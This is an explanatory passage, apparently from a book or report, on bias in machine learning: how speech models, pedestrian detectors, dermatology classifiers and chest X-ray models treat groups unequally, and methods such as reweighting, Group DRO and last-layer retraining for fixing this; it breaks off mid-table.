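In older voice assistants, the language model received only a transcript, which didn't carry the speaker's accent. Newer models process the sound directly, so a speaker's accent and apparent gender can affect the answer even if the model recognizes every word correctly.

In November 2026, the University of Washington described a study of how large language models, including two from Google and one from OpenAI, scored speech from job interviews, conference presentations and tests of spoken English. The speakers had American, British, Chinese, Indian or Nigerian accents. The models generally scored Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower for identical content, and mishearing does not explain this, because the models transcribed the accents well. The lower scores are hardest to justify in job interviews, where the same answer about a candidate's experience should get the same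 score. An examiner of spoken English may reasonably consider pronunciation.

A speaker's accent can also affect how helpful a model's answers are. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) used voice cloning to ask three models the same 40 questions in six accents, with a male and a female voice for each. They collected 2,880 answers, including answers to versions of the questions with hesitations. Eighteen people, who did not know which voice had asked the question, then picked the most and least helpful answers from sets of four. They rated answers to Indian voices highest, and answers to Eastern European and Chinese voices significantly lower than answers to American ones.

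The models were equally polite to everyone. The poor answers were mostly vague and about half as long as the good ones. An automated judge, Gemini 3 Flash, gave the lowest average helpfulness score to answers for Eastern European women, 3.15 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for southern British women. But its ratings showed no significant overall effect of accent, so a company that relied on this judge alone could have missed the problem.

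This experiment used only one person's voice for each combination of accent and gender, so its evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of answers. A peculiarity of one speaker could be mistaken for an effect of accent. Two of the models, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni, transcribed all the accents about equally well, with error rates between 5.8% and 9.1%. The third, LFM2-Audio, often failed at transcription, partly because it replied to the speaker instead. It had the largest gap in helpfulness between accents, but some of its poor answers may have come from misunderstanding the speech. Qwen3-Omni, the best of the three, gave only four answers that the automated judge rated unhelpful.

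In *VIBE*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) played recordings of real people, rather than synthetic voices, to 12 models and set five open-ended tasks, such as writing a story about an imaginary person or suggesting hobbies. For each task, they measured how much the answers differed between groups of speakers, on a scale from 0 to 100. With two groups, the score is the percentage of one group's answers that would have to change to match the other's. For example, if a model makes 30% of characters nurses and 10% mechanics when the speaker is a woman, does the reverse when the speaker is a man, and otherwise treats the two groups alike, the score is 20.

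| Task | Average score, men and women | Average score, six foreign accents |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hobbies | 14.0 | 12.3 |
| Writing a story | 12.1 | 9.9 |
| Profiling a shopper | 10.6 | 11.7 |
| Casting an actor | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| Reviewing a job candidate | 1.9 | 2.3 |

The highest score was 46, for the model DeSTA when it suggested hobbies to men and women. A score of 46 means that the answers for the two groups overlapped by 54%, although Lin and colleagues write that answers barely overlap at this level. The differences followed familiar stereotypes. DeSTA suggested cooking and yoga to women and hiking and martial arts to men, and its stories more often featured nurses and waitresses when the voice was a woman's.

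The models showed the least bias when reviewing job candidates, which seems to conflict with the University of Washington's results. In the main accent test, only DeSTA had a significant gap on this task. But the speakers all read the same passage, so the models had little to assess as an interview answer. Four of the 12 models scored exactly zero, as they would if they gave every speaker the same review. The low scores are reassuring about crude prejudice, but the University of Washington's test is closer to how an employer would use such a model.

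The format of a test also matters. Using the exam questions in synthetic speech described earlier, Wei and colleagues found nine models relatively robust to the speaker's gender but highly sensitive to the language and the order of the options. The speaker's voice can influence a rating of how impressive someone sounds more easily than an answer to a multiple-choice question, because only the question has a correct answer that does not depend on the speaker.

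### Good scores on standard bias tests

Developers often test new models on BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, and publish the results in a system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks. BBQ consists of short scenes with questions about people from different groups. Half of the scenes are ambiguous, so the right answer is "unknown". For example, an old man and a young man both apply for a job, and the question is which of them is bad with computers. The other scenes contain the answer.

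Choi, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *VoiceBBQ*, explain that the bias score considers only answers other than "unknown". In the original benchmark, the basic score is

s = 2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers other than "unknown") − 1

and for ambiguous scenes it becomes

(1 − accuracy) × s

Suppose a model answers "unknown" in 990 of 1,000 ambiguous scenes and gives the stereotyped answer in the other ten. Then s is 1, the worst possible value, but the reported score is only 0.01 × 1, or 1%. The low score is reasonable because the model rarely guesses, so it rarely does this kind of harm. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), a model the company has since replaced, reported scores within one percentage point of zero for both kinds of scene.

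A model can earn such a score and still fail the tests in this section. BBQ gives credit for declining to guess, but an employer who asks for a ranking or a score from one to five will not accept "unknown". Training on ratings also works best when the groups are named openly, as they usually are in BBQ, rather than implied by a dialect, a cautious phrase or an accent. Finally, each BBQ answer can be marked right or wrong on its own, but a score of three for one applicant looks wrong only when compared with a four for an otherwise identical applicant with a different voice.

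The same BBQ questions can give different results when a model hears them. Choi and colleagues turned the scenes into speech with 16 voices and tested two older models. For scenes about rich and poor people, switching between male and female voices changed LLaMA-Omni's bias score by 5.3 percentage points when the answer was clear and 3.5 when it was ambiguous. Qwen2-Audio's score hardly changed. The researchers attribute this to how the models process sound, but they had expected Qwen2-Audio to be the more sensitive of the two, which makes their explanation doubtful.

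An employer therefore cannot rely on a system card to learn how a model will treat its applicants. The employer would have to run matched applications through its own tool with the full prompt, because real employers add the kind of company details that brought back the gap in Karvonen and Marks's tests.

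## People and situations missing from the training data

If the retailer uses its screening tool in a new region, the applicants there may differ from those in its files. The retailer's options for dealing with this distribution shift depend on what has changed.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

The mix of inputs can change while the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. Suppose 1% of past applicants had served in the army, and in the new region 20% have. If a veteran with a given record is equally likely to do the job well in both places, the best rule has not changed. But the tool learned its rule for veterans from very few people, and it now applies that rule to a fifth of applicants.

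Base rates can also change, which is called label shift. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of cancerous skin lesions and 10% of harmless ones. In a cancer clinic where half of the lesions are cancerous, 90% of the flagged lesions are cancerous. In a general practice, perhaps 20 lesions in 1,000 are cancerous. The classifier flags 18 of those and 98 of the 980 harmless ones, so only 16% of the flagged lesions are cancerous, even though each type of lesion looks the same in both places.

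In the third kind, concept shift, the link between input and outcome changes. A year without work may have predicted poor performance in the retailer's old files. If a pandemic then closes most of the region's shops, a gap in someone's work history no longer predicts much about their performance. A tool trained on the old files will still penalise the gap, and adding more old files won't help.

### Reweighting

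If developers know how the mix of inputs or the base rates have changed, they can correct for it by multiplying each training example's loss by a weight:

weight = probability of such an example in use / probability of such an example in training

An example's contribution to the average loss is then

p_train × (p_use / p_train) × loss = p_use × loss

so training minimises the average loss for the people the system will actually serve. To adapt the cancer clinic's data to the general practice, for instance, developers would give each cancerous lesion a weight of 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04 and each harmless one a weight of 0.98 / 0.5 = 1.96. If the link between input and outcome has changed, they can't calculate the weights without collecting new outcomes.

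Reweighting works poorly when a group has few examples. Suppose a group makes up 0.1% of 10,000 training examples but 2% of users. Dividing its share of users by its share of the data gives each example a weight of 20, so the group's ten examples count as much as 200 but still contain information about only ten people. The average of ten measurements has a standard error of 32% of the spread between individuals, compared with 7% for 200 measurements. A single wrong label also does as much damage as 20 would without the weighting. If the group has no examples at all, the formula divides by zero, and there is nothing to apply a weight to.

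A group can also appear in the data but be missing from the situations that matter. *DrivIng* (2026), a large dataset for self-driving cars, has a rare class called "OtherPedestrian" with no labelled examples from the night-time drive. Giving the class more weight in training would only place more emphasis on examples from other times of day.

Combining datasets doesn't necessarily fill such gaps. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) merged fifteen driving datasets and still found too few rare scenes. In *nuScenes* (2019), a widely used driving dataset, the most common class has about 10,000 times as many labels as the rarest.

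### Why a classifier answers anyway

A standard classifier has no "none of these" option. It calculates a score for each category it knows and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, using the same formula that language models use for words. Suppose a car's software knows only cars, bicycles and pedestrians, and an object scores 1, 5 and 2. The probability of a bicycle is

e^5 / (e^1 + e^5 + e^2) = 94%

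Now suppose a strange object scores −9, −5 and −8 because it looks little like any of the three. The formula still gives a 94% probability of a bicycle, because it depends only on the differences between the scores.

A model's confidence can even rise as inputs get further from its training data. In the retailer's data, where suited applicants score 2 on average and unsuited ones 0, the log-odds of being suited are 2 × score − 2. A score of 2 gives a probability of 88%. A score of 10 gives more than 99.9999%, but the applicant may have taken a newer test with a different scale. Nobody in the training data scored anywhere near 10, so training never corrected the model's confidence in that range.

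### The Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any pedestrian crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It tracked her until the crash but never correctly predicted her path. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators as saying that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

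Several other safeguards failed. The software detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid Herzberg, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. Uber relied on the operator to act, but she had been streaming a television show on her phone. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. It criticised Uber's safety culture and found that Herzberg had crossed illegally, possibly with her judgment impaired by drugs.

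The crash is weaker evidence about training data than it first appears, because investigators identified a gap in the design, not a shortage of examples. It does show that a car can detect someone for more than five seconds and still hit her because its predictions fail. The situation was also foreseeable. The city later counted 66 pedestrians on that stretch of road in one day, although a nearby musical event probably raised the number. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

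Anyone might cross a road in the wrong place, so this was mainly a general safety failure. Such a failure is unfair when the unfamiliar cases mostly involve one group. Suppose a system makes errors in 2% of familiar cases and 40% of unfamiliar ones, regardless of group. If 1% of group A's cases and 30% of group B's are unfamiliar, the error rates are 2.4% for A and 13.4% for B.

### Which pedestrians detectors miss

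In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight widely studied pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. The table gives the average miss rate, which is the share of pedestrians the detectors failed to find. The skin-tone rows come from only one dataset, so they can be compared with each other but not with the other rows.

| | All images | Day | Night |
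|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Light skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Dark skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

All eight detectors missed significantly more children than adults. The more accurate detectors missed fewer of both, but the ratio of the children's miss rate to the adults' was larger. Cascade RCNN, one of the most accurate, missed 5.1% of adults and 26.6% of children. The night-time figure for children is imprecise because the night images contained only 71 children, judging from the published percentages.

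Children may be harder to detect partly because they are scarce in the training data. Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023) labelled more than 90,000 people in six driving datasets and found that only about 1% were children (*Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*). But children also take up less of the image, and Li and colleagues point out that small objects are harder to detect. Comparing children with adults of the same height in pixels would help separate the effect of scarcity from that of size.

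On average, the eight detectors missed dark-skinned and light-skinned people at almost the same rate, though three missed significantly more light-skinned people, by 2.2 to 3.9 percentage points. The images in this comparison all came from the United States. Fernández Llorca and colleagues found that dark-skinned people made up 12% and 18% of the people in the two datasets recorded at least partly in the United States, but were much scarcer in the others. The test therefore can't show how a detector trained only on European streets would perform.

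The eight detectors found women as easily as men by day, but at night six of them missed women significantly more often than men. A company that tested only in daylight would not find this gap. The dataset with the clearest gap had slightly more labelled women than men in its night-time test images, so a shortage of women is not an obvious explanation.

These miss rates come from research detectors working on single images. A self-driving car can combine several sensors and track a person over time, so the rates do not measure how often a car would fail to stop for someone.

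Adding a sensor can help a system detect groups that are rare in its training data. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* (2023) combined a detector that uses laser scans with one that uses camera images. Results were scored by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding objects without raising false alarms. The score for children rose to 32.1, from 6.0 for the best earlier method, while the score for adults was 89.2.

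Some of the remaining gap comes from detectors confusing children with adults, because a small child near the camera can look like a tall adult further away. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022) argues that this error is much less serious than failing to detect the child. It also notes that the standard benchmark combines adults, children and police officers into one pedestrian class. Adults dominate that class, so a detector can get a good score even if it rarely finds a child.

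### Wheelchair users

Wheelchair users are even rarer than children, making up under 1% of the people Fernández Llorca and colleagues labelled. Many driving datasets do not distinguish them from other pedestrians, so researchers cannot use those labels to calculate a separate miss rate for wheelchair users.

Researchers have begun to collect more images of people who use mobility aids. *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022) presents a dataset with 942 labelled instances of people with wheelchairs, walkers, canes and similar aids. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, provide more than 28,000 images, but the people in them are graduate students acting out scenes in a university car park. A detector can learn from these images what a wheelchair looks like, but the students may not move as people who depend on one do. The images also include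 only three wheelchairs, although wheelchairs vary widely. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, found that models that identified types of wheelchair well in clear photographs did worse when the images were heavily blurred.

The issue has become more pressing as driverless taxis reach new cities. When trials began in London in 2026, the artist and programmer Joseph Wilk said that the technology often mistakes wheelchairs for bicycles, though he gave no figures (Giles, 2026, *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'*). A campaigner in the same article also saw a benefit in driverless taxis, because some human drivers wrongly refuse to carry guide dogs.

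Adding more examples of wheelchair users to the training data may not help a model respond correctly to one who moves unusually. Jutta Treviranus, who directs an inclusive design centre in Toronto, described a 2013 test of several models for automated vehicles in This is HCD's *Dr. Jutta Treviranus* (2026). She tested them with a recording of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards through intersections, and every model's output was to drive on. After the developers added more data about wheelchair users, the models produced the same output with greater confidence.

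A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has seen n wheelchair users, all of whom moved in the direction they were facing. A standard estimate of the chance that the next one will do the same is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

With 20 examples this is 95%, and with 2,000 it is 99.95%. The extra data make the model more accurate for most wheelchair users but more likely to be wrong about this one. Treviranus was recalling old systems, without published measurements, so the account is better evidence for how the problem arises than for how common it is today.

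Data cleaning can make these gaps worse. Treviranus (2017) warns in *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!* that analysts often delete unusual records as noise, and that people with disabilities are more likely to produce such records. She also argues that disabled people do not form a cluster in the data because their needs differ so much. An average for "disabled people" may therefore describe hardly any of them.

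Disability is also harder to audit than age or sex. Trewin (2018), in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, notes that people often do not disclose a disability because they fear discrimination. Without that information, developers cannot give disabled people more weight in the training data or test how well the system works for them. Developers of self-driving cars can at least make the system rely less on categories. A car that measured where the wheelchair was going, and slowed down when its prediction was wrong, would not need training examples of people travelling backwards.

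### Skin disease on darker skin

The data for skin-disease classifiers has often included very few examples of dark skin. Researchers usually group skin by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, the lightest, to type VI, the darkest. *Towards Realization of Augmented Intelligence in Dermatology* (2021) describes a system whose validation data included just one case of type VI skin, so its measured accuracy for that group could only be 0% or 100%.

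To test dermatology classifiers on a range of skin tones, Daneshjou and colleagues assembled 656 images of skin lesions and confirmed each diagnosis by biopsy. An early version of their 2022 study, *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), reports that existing classifiers did worse on these images than on their original tests. Both dark skin and uncommon diseases contributed to the drop. One classifier's training images came from the same hospitals as the new images, so differences between hospitals were less likely to explain its drop.

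Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to measure the two causes separately. They fitted a simple classifier to the internal representations of each of four pretrained models. One specialised in skin cancer. Two, DermLIP and MONET, had learned from broader collections of dermatology images and text, and DINOv3 from ordinary photographs.

The researchers then tested the models on a second dataset, mostly of conditions other than cancer. The table shows balanced accuracy, which here means the share of correct answers in each category, averaged across categories. Guessing would score about 0.13 on the cancer data and 0.14 on the unfamiliar conditions.

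| Model | Skin cancer data | Unfamiliar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions, ten training examples per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer specialist | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| DermLIP | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| MONET | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| DINOv3 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The model specialised in cancer did best on familiar diseases and worst on unfamiliar ones, even though the researchers gave it labelled examples of the new conditions. Its representations barely distinguished between those conditions, probably because training to recognise cancer had discarded details needed to tell eczema from ringworm.

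On the biopsy-confirmed images, the gap between the skin-tone groups with the best and worst results was 0.10 to 0.18, depending on the model. Kunwor and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar diseases matter more than skin tone. The evidence that the cancer-specialist model performed much worse on unfamiliar diseases is convincing, but the comparison with skin tone is less so. The skin-tone test had only two possible answers, cancerous or harmless, and only 55 to 77 images per group. Chance alone would also produce some gap between the best and worst of three groups, because that gap can't be negative. The cancer-specialist model did worst on the lightest skin, while DINOv3 did worst on the darkest.

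Even if disease is the larger cause, the result can still be unfair to people with dark skin. Kunwor and colleagues point out that clinics with few resources often see more patients with darker skin and more infections and inflammatory conditions, which cancer datasets mostly leave out. Adding pictures of skin cancer on dark skin would therefore solve only part of these patients' problem.

### Do large pretrained models solve the problem?

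Broad pretraining helped in this experiment. DermLIP's balanced accuracy fell by 0.16 on the unfamiliar conditions, while the cancer-specialist model's fell by 0.41. With ten labelled examples per category, DermLIP reached a balanced accuracy of 0.41. Needing so few examples could make it practical for a clinic to adapt a model to its own patients, but that accuracy is far too low for a doctor to rely on. The four models also differed in design and amount of pretraining data, so the experiment can't show that breadth alone made the difference.

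Large medical models can still do very badly on dark skin. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) tested two of them, MedGemma 1.5 and LLaVA-Med, on ten common skin diseases. Both scored lowest for people with type VI skin, at 28.1% and 9.8% respectively. The paper promotes a competing model, and the mix of diseases may have differed between skin types, so skin tone may not explain the whole gap. Still, the scores show that large-scale pretraining doesn't guarantee adequate results for every group.

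### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Developers can design a system to detect unfamiliar inputs and pass them to a person, rather than try to cover every case in the training data. One common method compares the model's representation of a new input with those of its training examples. If the input is too far from all of them, the system makes no decision.

This safeguard can treat groups unequally. Suppose each input gets an unfamiliarity score, and developers set the threshold so that the system refers 5% of all users to a person. Group B makes up 2% of users, and group A makes up the rest. Each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for group A and on 1 for group B. The threshold is then about 1.7, and the system refers 4.6% of group A and 25% of group B. Referral may benefit a patient who gets a doctor's full attention, but it burdens a traveller who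 has to queue for a manual check at every border.

The method can also miss the cases that matter most. A wheelchair user who pushes herself backwards may look like any other wheelchair user in each image, so the car may treat the input as familiar. The relationship between the direction she faces and the direction she moves is different, but checking inputs alone cannot detect such a change.

Deepfake detectors offer indirect evidence of how uneven such errors can be. They judge whether a face is real or AI-generated, not whether it is unfamiliar, but they also encounter people and forgery methods that were not in their training data. A false alarm labels a real person as fake. According to *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026), researchers have found that the detectors' training sets consist overwhelmingly of white faces.

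*Data-Driven Fairness Generalization for Deepfake Detection* (2024) tested detectors on a dataset they had not trained on. Accuracy differed between racial groups by as much as 24.5 percentage points for one standard detector and 14.4 for another. A method designed to reduce the disparity still left a gap of 11.2 points. *FairReL* (2026) warns that a detector that is fair on its training data may not be fair on new forgeries or new populations.

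## Shortcuts that hold in training and fail in use

A model can also fail in situations that were present but rare in its training data. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general, such as the scenery that usually appears behind a certain animal. A model that relies on a shortcut does well until a case breaks the pattern.

Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up signals unrelated to the sums. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) gives several examples. One classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture, and another recognised wolves by the snow behind them. A model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on markers that differed between hospitals, because pneumonia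 was more common at some than at others.

### Why the exceptions get the errors

Training favours a shortcut that is easier to detect than the real evidence. Once the shortcut classifies most examples correctly, the loss on those examples is small, and learning the real evidence for them would barely lower the average loss. A large network can memorise the few exceptions individually instead of learning the real evidence from them.

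*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) uses invented data to show how a classifier comes to rely on a shortcut. One feature separated the two classes almost perfectly. A second feature, the shortcut, matched the right answer only about 90% of the time, but its values were four times as large, so a model would learn it faster. The data also contained 1,200 features of pure noise. A standard classifier used the shortcut for most examples and memorised the noise in the exceptions, where the shortcut was wrong. It did badly on new exceptions because their noise was different. An ordinary test set can hide this failure, because the shortcut works for most of its examples too.

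The errors become unfair when the exceptions are mostly people from one group. In the training images of CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. A model trained to recognise blond hair can therefore treat signs that someone is a woman as evidence that the person is blond. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained such a model, which classified 94.8% of the test images correctly but only 41.1% in the worst of the four combinations of sex and hair colour. The rarest combination, blond men, made up under 1% of the training images.

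### The Waterbirds test

Sagawa and colleagues also built Waterbirds, which has become a standard test for shortcuts. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or forest. The model has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background. Each combination of bird type and background is a group.

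| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 4% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1% |

Among images with a land background, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by about 62 to 1. Suppose a bird's appearance is 20 times as common among waterbirds as among landbirds. On water, the odds that it is a waterbird are 20 × 1,057 / 184, or about 115 to 1. On land, they are 20 × 56 / 3,498 = 0.32, or a probability of 24%. A model that weighs the evidence correctly for these data will therefore call the same bird a landbird when it appears on land. That answer is the most likely to be right for images with the same mix as the training data, but it fails if both kinds of bird appear equally often on each background.

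A standard model classified every training image correctly. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. The test images show each kind of bird equally often on each background, but Sagawa and colleagues weighted the average by each group's share of the training data. A group with a weight of about 1% can have an error rate of 40% and lower the average by less than half a point.

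### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, in which each group counts by its share. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimise

the largest of the groups' average losses

In the toy problem where 90% of people have the value −1 and 10% have +1, ordinary training produced −0.8. The new objective produces 0, which gives both groups a loss of 1 regardless of their relative sizes.

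Their method, group distributionally robust optimization or Group DRO, works as follows:

1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Pick a group at random, pick an example from it, and calculate the loss.
3. Multiply the group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on that example, with a step proportional to the group's weight.
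5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.1 and 2, and η is 0.1. If the losses don't change, the weights after ten examples from each group are 13% and 87%, so most of the training effort goes to the group with the higher loss. An earlier version of the method switched entirely to the worst group at each step, but the researchers found it could be unstable.

The new objective often changes little on its own. A large network can memorise all the training images, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so there is little loss left for either objective to reduce. On the celebrity photographs, Group DRO with default settings scored 41.1% in the worst group, the same as ordinary training.

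The researchers therefore used strong regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. One method penalises large values of the model's adjustable numbers. For Waterbirds, they made this penalty 10,000 times as strong as the default. Another method stops training early, in this case after one pass through the data. The table shows accuracy on the Waterbirds test images.

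| Settings | Average, ordinary training | Average, Group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Under ordinary training, regularisation greatly reduces accuracy on the worst-performing group. A regularised model cannot fit every example, and average accuracy falls least when the errors are concentrated in the smallest group. Group DRO protects that group, and because regularisation stops the model from memorising the images, its training accuracy carries over better to new ones.

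Small groups still lose more accuracy than large ones between training and testing. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C / √n to each group's loss, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant they tuned. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

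After the researchers tuned both methods, the average error rate was 3.0% for ordinary training and 6.5% for Group DRO. If the images in use resemble the training data, Group DRO will therefore make about twice as many errors overall, but far fewer in the worst-performing group. That trade-off will often be worthwhile for a medical test or a hiring tool.

### Balancing the data or retraining one layer

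Much simpler methods do about as well on most tests. Idrissi and colleagues discarded images at random until every group was the same size as the smallest one. For Waterbirds, this leaves only 224 of the 4,795 training images, 56 in each of four groups, but it removes the link between bird and background.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson kept all the data and changed only the model's last layer. In a typical image classifier, this layer takes the features that earlier layers have detected, multiplies each by a number that sets its influence, and adds up the results. The researchers suspected that the earlier layers had learned to recognise birds well, but that the last layer gave the background too much influence.

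To check, they tested models on birds against a plain grey background. For a model trained on the usual mix, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the normal test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. Even a model trained without any birds on the wrong background went from 38.4% to 94%. They then froze the earlier layers and trained a new last layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. The table gives the worst-group accuracies they compare. In the third task, a model predicts whether one sentence contradicts another, and the shortcut is a word such as "no" or "never".

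| Method | Waterbirds | Blond hair | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| Equal groups by discarding data | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| Retraining the last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |

The third task is the only one where Group DRO clearly outperforms discarding data. Retraining the last layer comes close to Group DRO on every task and takes minutes, but it has limits. In one artificial test, each image combined a very simple shortcut with a much harder real feature, and the two always agreed in training. Retraining the last layer of that model did not recover the real feature well.

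The table also overstates the advantage of the special methods, because ordinary training can do much better than its first row suggests. When Idrissi and colleagues tuned ordinary training as carefully as the other methods, it scored 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on blond hair. They chose the settings and when to stop training by worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy across four tests fell by 15.6 percentage points for ordinary training and 14.9 for Group DRO. Knowing the groups when choosing between models therefore seems to matter more than knowing them during training.

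Waterbirds makes that choice unusually easy because each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds in its validation set. The researchers could arrange this because they made the pictures themselves. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set.

### When group labels are missing or groups are tiny

Most developers do not have a list of which examples break a shortcut, and they may not know that the shortcut exists. A method called Just Train Twice guesses which examples these are. It trains a model briefly, assumes that its errors are mostly exceptions to a shortcut, and trains a second model that gives those examples more weight. In the tests by Idrissi and colleagues, it did barely better than well-tuned ordinary training, averaging 74.1% across the four tests compared with 73.5%. Giving each class equal weight, which needs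 no group labels, averaged 76.2%. Just Train Twice can also reinforce biased labels. If a supervisor has wrongly marked a good worker as unsuited and the first model predicts that the worker is suited, the prediction will count as an error, and the second model will give the wrong label extra weight.

Many methods described as working without group labels still need them for the validation set. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) puts Just Train Twice in a separate category for this reason. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses group labels to select the best version of every method it compares, including those that train without them.

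*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) avoids group labels at both stages. It uses a pretrained model to sort the images in each class into similar-looking clusters, on the assumption that images with the same shortcut will end up together. It then trains an image generator on the clusters, creates extra images for the rare ones, and retrains the last layer on synthetic images spread evenly over the clusters. Worst-group accuracy was 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on blond hair. The older methods that use group labels score slightly higher, so the advantage of *SAGE* is that it needs less information.

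The clusters matched the real groups well in two tests, with purities of 93.7% and 98.2%. In a third, purity was only 72.5% and worst-group accuracy was 79.1%. A rare cluster can also reflect something harmless, such as an unusual pose. The method is most likely to work when the shortcut is easy to see, such as a forest or an ocean.

Group DRO can work even with rough group labels. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the label for sex in the celebrity photographs with one for wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant labels, such as one for eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct label and 37.8% with ordinary training. The method is therefore worth trying when a developer suspects a shortcut but can label it only imperfectly.

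The choice of examples within each group matters, as well as the groups' proportions. *Mind the Tail* (2026) tested ways to choose a small training set from Waterbirds. Random selection gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%. A more favourable mix of groups gave 63.7%, still below the paper's own method. With the same number from each group, choosing easy examples gave 64.0%, while choosing difficult ones gave 52.2%, which cancelled the whole benefit of the better mix.

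Very small groups remain the hardest problem. Delzer and Bender retested several methods on sets of 1,000 images in which the smallest groups had eight images for training and two for validation. Tuning became unreliable with so few validation images, and an automated tool for finding the groups also performed poorly.

The most consistent method in their tests relies on human knowledge instead of group labels. Software edits an image just enough to change the model's answer, and a person or a more reliable model checks whether the correct answer has also changed. If only a watermark has changed, the edited image keeps its original label and is added to the training data. This creates examples of the rare combination and can work even when the original data contain none. The checker must be able to recognise the right answer, so medical images require a specialist's time.

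### Race, sex and age in medical images

Medical models can use a patient's demographic group as a shortcut. If a disease is more common among older patients in the training data, a model can use signs of age in a scan as evidence of the disease. It will then tend to miss the disease in young patients and overdiagnose it in old ones. Leaving age out of the records does not prevent this, because models can infer age, as well as sex, from the image.

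Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether this information is linked to unfair errors. They used six collections of chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, containing about 854,000 images. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston collection, varying the training method, settings and random starting point. The models' tasks were to detect an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung or fluid around the lungs, or to identify X-rays that showed nothing wrong.

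The researchers measured how much a model had encoded about patients' age, race or sex by using probes to predict these traits from its internal features. They then compared groups on the errors most likely to delay treatment. For the three diseases, this was the share of patients with the disease whom the model missed, and for "nothing wrong" it was the share of sick patients whom the model declared healthy. These error rates differed by as much as 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80.

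Models that encoded more about a group also had larger gaps.

| Task | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | Age | 0.82 |
| Nothing wrong | Sex and race combined | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
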